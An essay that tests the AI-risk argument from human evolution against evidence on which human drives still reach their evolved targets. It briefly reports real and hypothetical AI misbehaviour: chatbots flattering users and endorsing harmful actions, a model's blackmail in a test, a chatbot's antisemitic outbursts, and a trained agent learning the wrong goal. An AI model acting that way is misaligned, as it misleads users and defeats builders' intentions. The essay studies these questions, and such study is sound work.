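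Artificial companions are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72% had tried one and 13% talked to one every day. Nearly a third said these conversations were at least as satisfying as talking to human friends.

A chatbot can offer much of what people notice in a good listener, such as quick replies, interest and warmth. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. But a forager's companions mattered because they might share meat or carry her home if she broke a leg. A chatbot can give good advice about a broken leg, but it can't provide that kind of physical help, and it won't notice if its user stops coming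 to dinner.

If approval is rewarding in itself, as in Byrnes's proposed "approval reward", a flattering chatbot exaggerates the signs of approval that people respond to. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. People who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. They didn't seem to discount the praise, although a friend who always agreed would become less valuable as a source of advice.

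Chatbots appear less beneficial over weeks of use than in a single conversation. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the style and topic of conversation but not the amount, so loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot more.

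### Are mismatch stories too easy to invent?

Modern life differs from foraging in so many ways that one can propose a mismatch to explain almost any complaint. Depression, for example, could come from too little sunlight, too few relatives, too many strangers or the wrong fats. Even researchers who favour the approach can derive opposite predictions from it. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* suggests that choosing their own partners may make people less satisfied with their relationships, because they lose the benefit of their relatives' influence, or more satisfied, because they compromise less.

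Li and colleagues describe two explanations of depression after childbirth. One is that it results from a mismatch, because new mothers lack the family help, exercise and sunlight that foragers had. The other is that it is a working adaptation that leads a mother to invest less when her baby's prospects are poor. Both predict more depression among mothers with little support, so the higher rate among these mothers doesn't show which explanation is right.

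A plausible explanation based on a supernormal stimulus can also be wrong. Biologists have argued that the intense begging of cuckoo chicks makes the birds that raise them bring extra food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, did not feed their nestlings more when they heard recordings of these calls, and the males fed their nestlings less.

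Li and colleagues ask researchers to make such claims testable by stating what a mechanism evolved to do, what cues it uses and what has changed. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (Lea, Clark and colleagues, 2023) adds three requirements for diseases: the condition should be more common in the new environment, it should depend on a particular feature of that environment, and researchers should be able to show how that feature causes it.

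Heart disease meets the first two requirements well. It is rare in small-scale societies that forage or farm for their own food, and it tends to increase as they industrialize. Hadza and Tsimane adults get over two hours of moderate or vigorous exercise a day. People in industrial countries who are about this active also have low rates of heart disease, so there is a dose effect as well as a difference between societies. Lea and colleagues warn that no living society is a copy of the past, and that such groups also differ in medical care, infections and age.

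The third requirement is harder to meet at the level of genes. Lea and colleagues know of only a handful of clear cases. In one, variants of the gene *APOL1* that protect people in Africa against a parasite raise the risk of kidney disease among African Americans.

Comparable tests support the view that overeating is a drive that misfires. Amanda McGrosky and colleagues (2025) measured energy use in 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including foragers, herders and office workers. They estimated that eating more had contributed about ten times as much to obesity as using less energy. Hall's trials add experimental evidence that changing the food can make the same people eat more.

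The evidence that artificial companions cause harm is still much weaker. Heavier users are lonelier, which looks like a dose effect, but nobody has shown whether use causes loneliness or loneliness causes use. The case for blaming pornography for the decline in sexual activity is even weaker, because masturbation among teenagers fell too.

A mismatch claim should also specify whether it means harm to the person or fewer descendants. A heart attack at 75 is a serious harm, but it has little effect on how many descendants a person leaves. Contraception can reduce that number without harming the person.

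### Which motive does the correcting?

Barrett thinks people can escape supernormal stimuli because, unlike Tinbergen's birds, they have a "giant brain" capable of self-control. People try to resist these stimuli by reading food labels, setting limits on their phones and injecting semaglutide. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) found that people given an app for limiting their own screen time used their phones 16% less, without being paid to.

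Someone can reason that eating a third slice of cake is a mistake, but only if they want something else more. Amy Gorin and colleagues (2004) asked 917 Americans who had lost weight and kept it off what had made them start. The most common answers were a medical event (23%), reaching their highest weight ever (21%) and seeing themselves in a photograph or mirror (13%). Fear of illness and concern for one's appearance are at least as old as the desire for sweet food.

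Some corrections to misfiring drives depend on other motives. In December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms, after a campaign in which bereaved parents were prominent. Joshua Grubbs and colleagues (2019) found that 11% of American men felt at least somewhat addicted to pornography, and that moral disapproval of it made people more likely to feel addicted at any given level of use. People who disapprove may want to stop partly because of their church or family.

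People even use one misfire to correct another. Someone who buys diet soda usually knows it has no calories and chooses it for that reason, to stay healthy or slim.

*Eating Disorders* argues that abundant food has set appetite against the wish to attract a mate, because people can now easily eat enough to change their bodies in ways they think unattractive. That wish can restrain appetite, but it can also misfire. If a teenager compares her body with thousands of pictures of unusually thin women, her wish to be attractive is responding to an exaggerated cue and can lead her to starve herself.

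Hardly anyone corrects a drive in order to leave more descendants. Some women take appetite drugs because losing weight may help them conceive, though doctors tell them to stop the drug before they try. But these women do it because they want a baby to love, not because they want more descendants.

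## Features that predict whether a drive carries over

Some drives misfire far more often than others. The table compares eight drives. Its target test entries are judgements about ordinary modern lives, not measured rates.

| Drive | Cue | Target | Persistence test | Target test | Fitness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for sweetness | Sweet taste | Energy-rich food | Passes | Passes with fruit, fails with diet soda | Fails where food is plentiful |
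| Sexual desire | A possible partner's looks and behaviour | A willing partner | Passes | Passes with partners, fails with pornography | Fails with contraception |
| Parental care | Birth, infant features, daily contact | One's own child | Passes | Mostly passes | Basic care passes, extra investment adds little |
| Attachment to siblings | A mother's care for a newborn, a shared childhood | Siblings | Passes | Mostly passes | Unmeasured |
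| Desire for respect | Approval and deference | Respect from people who might help | Passes | Passes among acquaintances, less often among strangers | Passes weakly for many men, mixed for women |
| Fairness | Someone taking more than local rules allow | Partners who take more than a fair share | Passes | Mostly passes | Unmeasured |
| Empathy | Signs of distress | One's own young and companions | Passes | Mostly passes, but extends to strangers and animals | Unmeasured |
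| Desire for company | Faces, voices, attention | Companions who might help | Passes | Passes with friends, fails with chatbots | Unmeasured |

All eight drives are still strong, so the persistence test can't show which are more robust. The fitness test doesn't help much either, because few researchers have counted the descendants of, say, people who care a lot about fairness. A feature that predicts whether a drive carries over therefore has to explain the results of the target test.

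### How cheaply technology can fake the cue

Sucralose is roughly 600 times as sweet as sugar, so 65 milligrams can replace the approximately 39 grams of sugar in a can of cola, whereas the experience of growing up with a brother is much harder to imitate.

Some fake cues arise by accident. Petrels and albatrosses find food partly by smelling dimethyl sulfide, which algae release when krill eat them. *Why do seabirds eat plastic?* (2016) describes how Matthew Savoca and colleagues tied bags of plastic beads to buoys off California. After three weeks the beads smelled of dimethyl sulfide, because algae had coated them. Seabirds that track this smell were nearly six times as likely to eat plastic as those that don't.

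Fake cues do little harm if nobody has a reason to make them, even when they are easy to make. Disgust is easy to trigger falsely, since Paul Rozin and colleagues (1986) found that people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces. Most disgust still concerns things that could make people ill, probably because there is little money in selling revolting objects. Companies profit from faking cues that attract people.

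A drive may look durable only because engineers haven't yet learned to fake the cue it responds to. The availability and price of fakes change over time. In 2000, no machine could hold a conversation like an attentive friend, and now anyone with a phone can try one for free.

### Sensations and learned models of people

Diet soda tastes sweet even to someone who knows it has no calories. The desire for respect depends much more on what a person has learned about other people, and people have sought respect through yams, scientific citations and job titles.

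*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* uses honeybees to explain how a mechanism can change what it produces and still do its job. A bee that has found flowers dances to show the others where to fly. One dance may send them 100 metres north and another 100 metres south, but both lead to nectar. Similarly, a child who learns what the neighbours admire can win respect in a village or a university. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* argues that many modern customs are flexible products of evolved psychology and needn't count as mismatches.

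Some drives may have been under stronger selection for flexibility than others. *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty* (Egeland, 2024) discusses traits that stay useful in radically new environments. One possible cause is variability selection, in which repeated environmental change favours traits that work under many conditions. This may apply more to the desire for respect than to the taste for sweetness, because the skills that earned respect probably varied between foraging groups, while sweet fruit supplied energy throughout primate evolution.

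People can still go wrong when they rely on a learned model. *Too Materialistic to Get Married and Have Children?* suggests that showing off was manageable in a village of 100 to 150 people, and that modern materialism may be a misfire of the same drive. Readers also cry over characters they know are fictional. But a simple cue works well as long as the environment stays the same. Attachment to siblings, for example, relies on fairly simple cues and still usually forms between real siblings.

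Learning ability alone is a poor predictor of which animals escape from misleading cues, according to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019), which gives the human attraction to sugar and fat as an example.

### Correction by relatives and rivals

People object when someone else's behavior would take something from them. If a father tries to take the wrong child home from nursery, another parent will stop him. If a scientist claims credit for a colleague's discovery, the colleague will complain. Nobody objects when a stranger drinks a diet soda, because it takes nothing from anyone else.

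Such complaints matter because animals can learn from a mistake only if they find out about it. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* points out that many frogs leave a pond after laying their eggs. If the pond now dries up too early, a female never sees her tadpoles die and has no reason to choose a deeper one next time. A person who trusts a cheat, however, will often hear about the cheating from friends.

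However, other people have their own interests. Rivals for university places push parents to spend more time preparing their children, even if the extra time doesn't change who gets in. A flatterer may give immediate approval in the hope of getting a loan. Quick feedback can also reinforce a mistake. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats because the discarded fish are an easy meal for adults, but those fish are poor food for their chicks.

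Correction probably works best when whoever can correct a misdirected drive loses something by the mistake. If a parent picks up the wrong child at a nursery, the child's own mother has a reason to correct the mistake because she wants her child back. A social media company lacks that kind of reason when a user mistakes a stranger for a friend, since it loses nothing.

### Several cues at once

*Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018) proposes that species are easier to trap if they are bad at weighing additional cues, or if they prefer cues more extreme than any in nature. The study tested flies whose young live in water. These flies look for horizontally polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly in a horizontal plane, as they do after reflecting off water. Light reflected off natural water is about 30% to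 80% polarized, while light reflected off asphalt and glass can be nearly 100% polarized.

In an experiment beside five tributaries of the Hudson River, trays of oil that polarized light to different degrees caught 6,720 flies. In all seven families common enough to analyse, more flies landed in the more strongly polarizing trays, including those that polarized light more than water can. Many such insects may use no other cue to find water, so they have no way to tell that they are about to lay eggs on a road.

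A second cue can make an animal more certain of what it has detected. *Paternal response to novel predator exposure correlates with transgenerational response in offspring* cites an experiment in which perch reduced their feeding more when they could both see and smell a predator than when they could only see it or only smell it.

Requiring cues to agree makes a brain miss more real cases, though. Suppose each of three independent cues is present in 90% of real cases and 10% of false ones. A brain that responds only when all three are present responds to just 0.1% of false cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) but misses 27% of real ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A brain that responds to any one of them misses only 0.1% of real cases but responds to 27% of false ones.

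Animals should respond to weaker cues when missing a real one would do more harm than a false alarm. Sih, Ferrari and Harris (2011), in *Evolution and behavioural responses to human-induced rapid environmental change*, expect prey that rarely escape an attack to react to very general signs of danger, since ignoring one predator could be fatal. Prey that wait for two specific cues are more likely to ignore a predator they have never met. By the same reasoning, human parents should need only weak cues to start caring for a baby, because a forager who rejected her own baby lost far more than one who briefly cuddled someone else's.

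People sometimes fail to identify the real thing because a cue is missing. William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran (1997) studied a man who, after a head injury, insisted that his parents were impostors when he saw them but accepted them as his parents on the telephone. They suggested that he recognized their faces but no longer felt the usual warmth on seeing them.

The table gives this feature only mixed support. People usually become attached to their actual siblings, even though one of the two cues can be enough to trigger the attachment. Cues also offer less protection when one machine can fake them all, as a video of an artificial person does with a face, a voice and sympathetic words.

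### Whether the drive sates

Thirst stops when people have had enough water, so very few people in rich countries drink a harmful amount, even though tap water is almost free. Hunger also eases after a meal, but less reliably. Barbara Rolls and colleagues (1981) found that people ate about a third more when given sandwiches with four different fillings than when given sandwiches with only one. People tire of a particular food before they are full, and supermarkets make it easy to switch to another.

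Satiation has more effect on how much people pursue than on what they pursue. Parental love is hardly ever sated, yet it usually stays directed at the right child. The desire for respect is also hard to satisfy, yet people can spend their lives seeking it from colleagues who really could help them.

A fake that satisfies a drive may do more harm than one that doesn't. A hungry person who drinks a diet soda is still hungry and will look for food, but a lonely person who feels better after an evening with a chatbot has less reason to phone a friend.

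### Institutional support

Institutions can help a drive carry over by keeping its cue linked to its target. Hospitals put matching identity bands on mothers and newborns, and courts make employers pay the wages they agreed to. But ties between cousins weakened where churches and states stopped supporting clans.

Some drives survive even institutions designed to weaken them. Kibbutz parents still preferred their own children after decades in which the children slept in communal houses. Institutions can also support drives that misfire in modern conditions, such as the taste for sugar. In the 1990s, many American school districts signed contracts that paid them to sell one company's soft drinks. Institutional support therefore seems to matter most for weaker attachments, and to affect how people act on stronger ones.

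### Sweetness and a particular child

The taste for sweetness and attachment to one's child differ most clearly in what a substitute must provide to trigger them. Sweetness begins when a molecule binds to receptors on the tongue. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes the response as an if–then rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it immediately. The rule doesn't depend on where the food came from, so a chemist can reproduce the whole cue by making the right molecule.

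Parents respond quickly to a baby's face, but their bond with a particular baby takes longer to form. A newborn feeds about eight times a day, or more than 700 times in the first three months. At around six to eight weeks the baby begins to smile at people, and later it protests when familiar carers leave. The parent learns which cry means hunger and which song calms the baby at night. To produce a similar bond, a manufactured substitute for the baby would have to keep responding to the same parent for months.

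The two drives also differ in whether they can be satisfied by substitutes. A person who likes sweet things will happily switch from one brand of soda to another, but a parent who loves their daughter Anna won't exchange her for a healthier or better-behaved girl. Once the bond has formed, a fake would have to resemble Anna and share her history, not just resemble babies in general.

This makes the bond hard to redirect later, but parents can still bond with the wrong child in the early months. In 1994, a clinic in Cannes accidentally gave two families each other's daughters. The families discovered the mistake ten years later, and both kept the girl they had raised. Parental care had missed its evolved target in both homes since the first week, yet the parents were as attached to the girl they raised as they would have been to their biological daughter.

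The cues that bond a parent to a particular infant are sometimes easy to fake. When a ewe's lamb dies, a shepherd can skin it and tie the pelt to an orphan, and the ewe will often let the orphan suckle because it smells familiar. Human parents are harder to fool because they have so much contact with their baby, recognize it by many cues, and know other people who can tell whose baby it is.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets an immediate response, the liking for sweetness, against a relationship. The immediate response to a baby's face is a closer match, and it is about as easy to fake, since puppies, dolls and cartoon animals all trigger it.

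A few robots have inspired something closer to a lasting bond. Sony stopped repairing its original Aibo robot dogs in 2014, and a Buddhist temple in Japan has since held funerals for hundreds of them. The owners had spent years with a machine that responded to them, which suggests that such a bond takes time but doesn't require a living creature.

### Eight drives and six features

With only eight drives to explain, almost any feature might seem to predict which ones carry over. Suppose that four do and four don't, and that we pick four at random as our prediction of which carry over. The chance of classifying all eight correctly is 1 in 70, and the chance of getting at least six right is 17 in 70. If we try six features that each pick four drives, and each is unrelated to the outcome and to the others, the chance that at least one gets six or more right is about 81%.

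The people who choose and describe the examples already know the results. The taste for sweet food appears in discussions of mismatch because its failure is so obvious, while hardly anyone asks whether curiosity or the urge to play has carried over. And someone who knows that parental love has lasted will find it easy to decide that its cue is hard to fake.

Social drives may seem to carry over better than bodily appetites partly because we describe the social ones more loosely. "The taste for sweetness" is a much narrower description than "fairness". If we called that appetite "the wish to eat", it would seem to carry over well, because it nearly always leads people to food. Parental care would seem to carry over badly if we described it as "the response to big eyes and round cheeks".

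*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a narrow description makes a mismatch easier to study. Water insects lay eggs on solar panels, and Gábor Horváth's team traced this to polarized light. When the team added white borders, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. Hardening of the arteries is harder to study because several traits together produce it, and researchers must first identify them. Lloyd and colleagues answer the complaint that such explanations are "just-so stories" by saying that the phrase is only another name for an untested hypothesis.

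Biologists can test predictions about traps on far more than eight cases. Avery-Gomm, Potapova and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency of plastic occurrence varies across phylogeny but not ecology in seabirds*, collected records of 93,281 birds from 240 species. The best predictor of which species contained plastic was how closely they were related. On average, 48% of petrels, albatrosses and their relatives contained plastic, compared with 5% of penguins. Diet, feeding method, body mass and life on the open ocean had no consistent effect, although the researchers had expected them to matter.

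This doesn't contradict Savoca's finding about smell, because Avery-Gomm and colleagues didn't analyze the birds' senses. They also couldn't properly account for how much plastic each species encountered. But Savoca's paper, *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds*, compared only petrels and their relatives. Together, the two studies suggest that knowing which specific cue an animal uses is more informative than knowing its general way of life. Plausible features chosen in advance can still fail as predictors, even with hundreds of species to compare.

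*Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) predicts which animals will mistakenly approach, avoid or ignore something new, and how severe the mistake will be. Predictions about people tend to start from changes in the environment instead. Li and colleagues, for example, expect problems with the mechanisms people use to judge potential partners, rivals, social support and food, because modern people meet more strangers, live further from relatives and eat processed food. Such predictions don't explain why the same change would disrupt one drive more than another.

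### Two predictions that could fail

If the main threat to a drive is easily available imitations of what it seeks, and if people judge respect partly by who gives it, then convincing artificial companions should replace human company more than they replace the pursuit of human respect. An attentive chatbot supplies most of what makes company pleasant, but its admiration will impress few of the user's colleagues, and rivals will still compete for promotions.

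Researchers could test this by giving half of 2,000 volunteers an artificial companion for a year and the other half a film subscription. They would record time spent with friends, effort to earn respect at work or in clubs, and how many people each volunteer could ask for a lift to hospital. The companion group should lose more time with friends than the film group, while its efforts to earn respect should fall less, if at all. The prediction fails if time with friends doesn't fall, or if efforts to earn respect fall just as much.

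The other prediction is that, if a parent's bond depends on long, responsive contact, an artificial infant's realistic face alone shouldn't produce it. To test this, researchers could give each adult one of three identical-looking robot babies to look after for six months. One would barely respond, another would respond but lose its memory every night, and the third would learn to recognize its carer. They would then offer each adult money to exchange the robot for an identical new one. Adults whose robot had learned to recognize them should demand much more money than the others.

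The prediction fails if people demand as much to give up the unresponsive robot, since appearance would then be enough. It also fails if they demand equally little for all three, because something else, such as birth or the knowledge that a child is alive, must then be protecting the bond.

Caring briefly for an artificial baby doesn't seem to satisfy the wish for a real one. Sally Brinkman and colleagues (2016) studied an Australian school programme that tried to discourage teenage pregnancy by sending girls home for a weekend with a doll that cried until they fed, rocked or changed it. By the age of 20, 8% of the girls in the programme had given birth, compared with 4% of those at other schools.

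## What lasting drives show about the argument concerning AI

Most of the eight drives still usually reach what they evolved to pick out. Whether this counts against the argument about AI depends on which of its steps requires human values to have come loose. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly tell it as a story, but it can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by a single standard, inclusive fitness.
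2. Those ancestors did not want fitness. They wanted things that led to it at the time, such as food, sex and their children's welfare.
3. Once people had transformed their surroundings, getting what they wanted no longer reliably led to fitness.
4. Their wants also came loose from the things they had evolved to pick out. (Lasting drives count against this premise.)
5. Training an AI is enough like natural selection for the same things to happen.
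6. A very capable AI will therefore pursue ends its builders didn't intend, and people would find the results almost worthless.

A mother's love for the child she raises counts against premise 4 but does not affect the others. Falling birth rates support premise 3, although Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, and Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), count humanity's growth and survival as success by the standards of natural selection.

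Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares stated premise 4 separately in 2022, and they could drop it. The argument still works without it if what the builders of an AI want corresponds to fitness, since people don't pursue fitness. But what the builders want could correspond to a drive's target. If engineers train an AI to care about people, much as selection favoured parents who cared about their children, the human record is alarming only if premise 4 is true. Much of the debate since 2022 has been about which of these two comparisons to make.

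### Children without genomes

Soares answers people who cite parental love by saying that parents can love their children without pursuing fitness. His example of children who leave their genomes behind for silicon was meant to show this. The two families in Cannes faced a similar choice in real life and kept the daughters they had raised, as he would predict.

Soares has a similar example about pleasure. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. The offer also includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for any loss in your appeal to partners. Someone who wanted fitness would accept, but he would refuse.

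*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse genes with molecules, when selection preserves heritable traits. Human red blood cells discard their DNA, and other cells don't fill up with spare copies, although making them would take few resources. On this view, a parent who wants to pass on some of her traits already wants her genes to spread, whatever material carries them.

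The point about traits is correct, but Soares could adapt his example so that the child on silicon also replaces every trait that came from the parents. That child would add nothing to the parents' fitness under either definition, and most parents would presumably still love the child.

### When small gaps grow

Soares also argues that a nearly right goal may not be good enough. When a mind has few options, the choice that best serves one goal often serves a similar goal too. With many more options, the best choices tend to be extreme, and similar goals can lead to very different choices.

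Suppose a builder values both safety and freedom, and scores a society by multiplying the units of effort it spends on each. The society has 100 units, and an even split scores 50 × 50 = 2,500. An AI that cares only about safety but can move just two units from freedom to safety lowers the score to 52 × 48 = 2,496, which the builder would hardly notice. If it can move every unit, the score falls to 100 × 0 = 0.

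The loss is total because this AI gives no weight to freedom. An AI that cared about both but leaned towards safety might choose 60 for safety and 40 for freedom, which scores 2,400. A small gap is therefore much more dangerous when the AI's goals leave something out than when they only weigh it differently.

Parental love reflects only part of evolutionary fitness, because parents care about how each child fares rather than how many descendants they will have. Parents with contraception and money have used both to do more for fewer children. Their greater power has widened the gap between love and fitness, but they still direct that love at their children.

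Soares considers the hope that an AI might become fair and cooperative because it would have limited computing power and live among others who could decide whether to trust it. Similar pressures may have made people fair and cooperative. He calls this hope wishful thinking but leaves the argument for another time. Objections from others do seem to help correct a person's sense of fairness. But those who objected could usually resist or refuse to cooperate, and people facing a much more powerful AI might not be able to.

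### Was fitness ever a target?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala rejects premise 1. He imagines a breeder selecting for light colour among 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light variant. After one round of breeding, the light variant makes up 67.5%. Each light copy has left 45 copies on average, and each dark copy has left 32.5. These averages are the variants' fitness. The breeder selected for light colour rather than fitness, and the averages measure how strong that selection was.

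In nature, the trait that selection favours can change. English peppered moths became darker when soot blackened the cities, and lighter again when the air cleared. Sotala concludes that we should expect people to want the particular things that selection favoured, such as their children's survival, rather than fitness itself, and that people mostly do want those things. An AI that engineers train for one constant purpose might keep to it even better, because it would have fewer competing motives.

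Sotala describes the mechanism correctly, but fitness is still part of the explanation. A moth breeder prefers light moths before any of them reproduce. Nature has no breeder, and the successful dark moths and the successful light ones had in common that they left more offspring. Premise 1 can therefore be reduced to the claim that selection kept whatever raised fitness, with no mention of a target. The process still produced people who can understand fitness and don't pursue it.

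Sotala also thinks contraception changed less than people suppose, because foragers already limited their families through infanticide and neglect. One critic replied that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, since it comes after a dangerous and demanding pregnancy. The critic also noted that sperm banks let a man have hundreds of children with little effort. The Dutch donor had at least 550 children this way, but very few men want to do the same.

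Sotala accepts that old drives can have very different results in new surroundings, but he denies that human history shows a catastrophic change in values. He thinks people from the distant past would understand a story about healers who destroyed a disease forever, even if they wondered why the healers had bothered to cure other tribes. His critics think different results are worrying even without a change in values. One noted that old motives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death led to the eradication of smallpox, which nobody could have predicted from how foragers behaved.

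### A designer returns after 100,000 years

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, by Byrnes, answers Sotala with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants each human to nearly maximize their own inclusive fitness, so she gives them drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, where they do well, and leaves them alone until 2025.

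When Ev returns, people still like sweet food and sex, as Sotala would point out. But they also take Ozempic to weaken the hunger she gave them, and explore video game landscapes without leaving the house. Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised, and that people who build AI may be surprised in the same way. He doesn't claim that she would be disappointed, since she is fictional and could have had many different aims.

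A drive can produce surprising results without having drifted. Ev couldn't have foreseen that scientists would compete for citations, but a scientist whose colleagues respect her has still reached the target of the drive for status. Byrnes himself thinks that technology can't yet exploit social drives very effectively, and that people's deepest values still centre on other people. He worries that convincing virtual friends will change this.

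### Reward circuitry and learned values

Quintin Pope, whose work Byrnes also reviews, rejects premise 5. Selection can change only the genome, which helps to build the brain's reward circuitry, the innate machinery that makes sweetness pleasant and injury painful. The brain then learns for a lifetime without further adjustment by selection. Pope calculates that a brain making only two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Engineers can shape an AI much more directly, because gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the AI's own connections to improve its results.

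Pope therefore thinks the right comparison is between a person's reward circuitry and the values that person learns from it. On this view, a forager and an office worker are two separate training runs. They started with similar innate rewards but learned from different surroundings, so comparing them doesn't show how a mind behaves when conditions change after its training.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a similar argument against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They point out that a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, and conclude, "You do get what you train for."

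The history of moneylending is less reassuring. The medieval Church taught that charging interest was a sin, but Italian bankers who had grown up with this teaching disguised interest as profit from exchanging currencies. Some later left money in their wills to make amends, so they had apparently learned the value but did not always act on it.

Direct training can also teach a machine the wrong thing. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In the terms used for drives, it had learned to follow a cue, the corner, instead of the target, the cheese.

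If reward circuitry corresponds to the training signal, as in Pope's comparison, then an innate drive is part of the training rather than a result of it. Learned attachments that survive a later change in conditions are therefore more relevant evidence than lasting innate drives. For example, many migrants who grew up in a village and moved to a foreign city still support their families, though partly from obligation and self-interest.

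### Byrnes's attempt to reconcile the two sides

Byrnes agrees with Pope that learning within a lifetime is the closer comparison, but he is less optimistic about what it implies. He contrasts the claim that abilities generalize further than values with the claim that values generalize further than abilities. Pope and Beren Millidge defend the second claim, arguing that it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but opposes making one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could likewise apply them to things nobody knows how to do yet.

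People on Yudkowsky and Soares's side reply that an AI's good motives may not last through its own discoveries. An AI that keeps inventing things also changes its options and the concepts it thinks with.

Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends partly on how much an AI learns without people. Scientific progress requires producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. If people take part throughout, they can clarify what they want whenever a discovery gives the AI new options. Ev gave no such guidance for 100,000 years, but AI companies can supervise their systems much more closely.

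Byrnes is still mostly pessimistic because he expects that AIs will eventually do all this without people. He also doubts that obedient AIs would be enough. Governments already fund virus research that he considers far too dangerous, and an AI that followed their preferences would help with it.

As an alternative, he suggests giving AIs human-like social and moral drives and then accepting what they come to want, as each generation does with the next. In his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. Nobody yet knows how to program the right drives.

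Lasting drives support this proposal more directly than any other because they show that social motives can survive enormous changes in technology. But people with those motives also firebombed Tokyo and built factory farms, so an AI with human-like drives could still do terrible things.

### Concepts that AIs learn from people

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points to another difference between natural selection and AI training. Early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, but AIs learn concepts such as honesty and harm early in training, from a vast amount of human writing. Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks that learning the concept early makes it more likely to shape the AI's motives.

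In human evolution, having a concept of something was not enough to produce a desire for it. Our ancestors knew what grandchildren were, but few people have an overriding wish for as many as possible, even though such a wish would have served fitness far better than a taste for sugar. One possible reason is that genes can't easily attach a reward to a concept the brain has learned, which was Sutskever's puzzle about status. Gradient descent, by contrast, can change the connections between a learned concept and behaviour. Carlsmith's argument is therefore stronger when combined with Barnett and colleagues' point about training methods.

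Evidence about the motives of real AIs is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour that they attribute to "alien drives", including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic remarks by the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours, and that a theory with no testable predictions about present AIs can't be shown to be wrong. These cases are indeed poor evidence of alien motives. But a very powerful AI with human motives could still be dangerous, since people have committed atrocities for recognizably human reasons.

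Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, also knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had turned against people to pursue a strange goal. He still thinks it quite plausible that AIs' motives are strange. He mainly objects to the argument's conclusion. He accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals could ruin the future, but says builders could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seek power. Such an AI might be safe even with strange motives, just as image classifiers can be reliable without seeing pictures as people do. But he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on an AI smarter than people being safe despite strange motives.

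*The Evolution Argument Sucks* recommends giving up the comparison with evolution altogether, because experiments on AIs should now outweigh it. Similarly, casualty figures from past wars may help predict those of the next one, but they are of little use once a war is under way, because direct reports are much better evidence. The essay accepts only that selecting minds by some standard can produce minds that don't aim to meet it.

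This is a good reason to prefer experiments when estimating how present AIs behave. But Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with AIs far more capable than any researchers have tested. Applying the experimental results to those systems also requires an assumption about what will stay the same.

### What each side must concede

Yudkowsky and Soares must concede that human evolution doesn't show that values generally diverge from what selection favored. They need a separate argument that engineers who can adjust an AI's connections directly will fail as selection did.

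Critics of the argument must concede that people don't pursue fitness, and that changes people made themselves have greatly weakened the link between what people want and their fitness. They must also accept that some drives miss their targets, and that others may have stayed on target only because nobody could make a convincing substitute. Human evolution is a single case, so it can show that such failures are possible but not how likely they are in AI.

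A drive that stays on target is useful to an AI's builders only if they chose the right target. Suppose a company wants a helpful chatbot but trains it on users' ratings, and the chatbot develops a drive for their approval. It might keep seeking real users' approval for decades, however much the world changed, and so pass the target test, but it would also flatter people who needed to hear that they were wrong.
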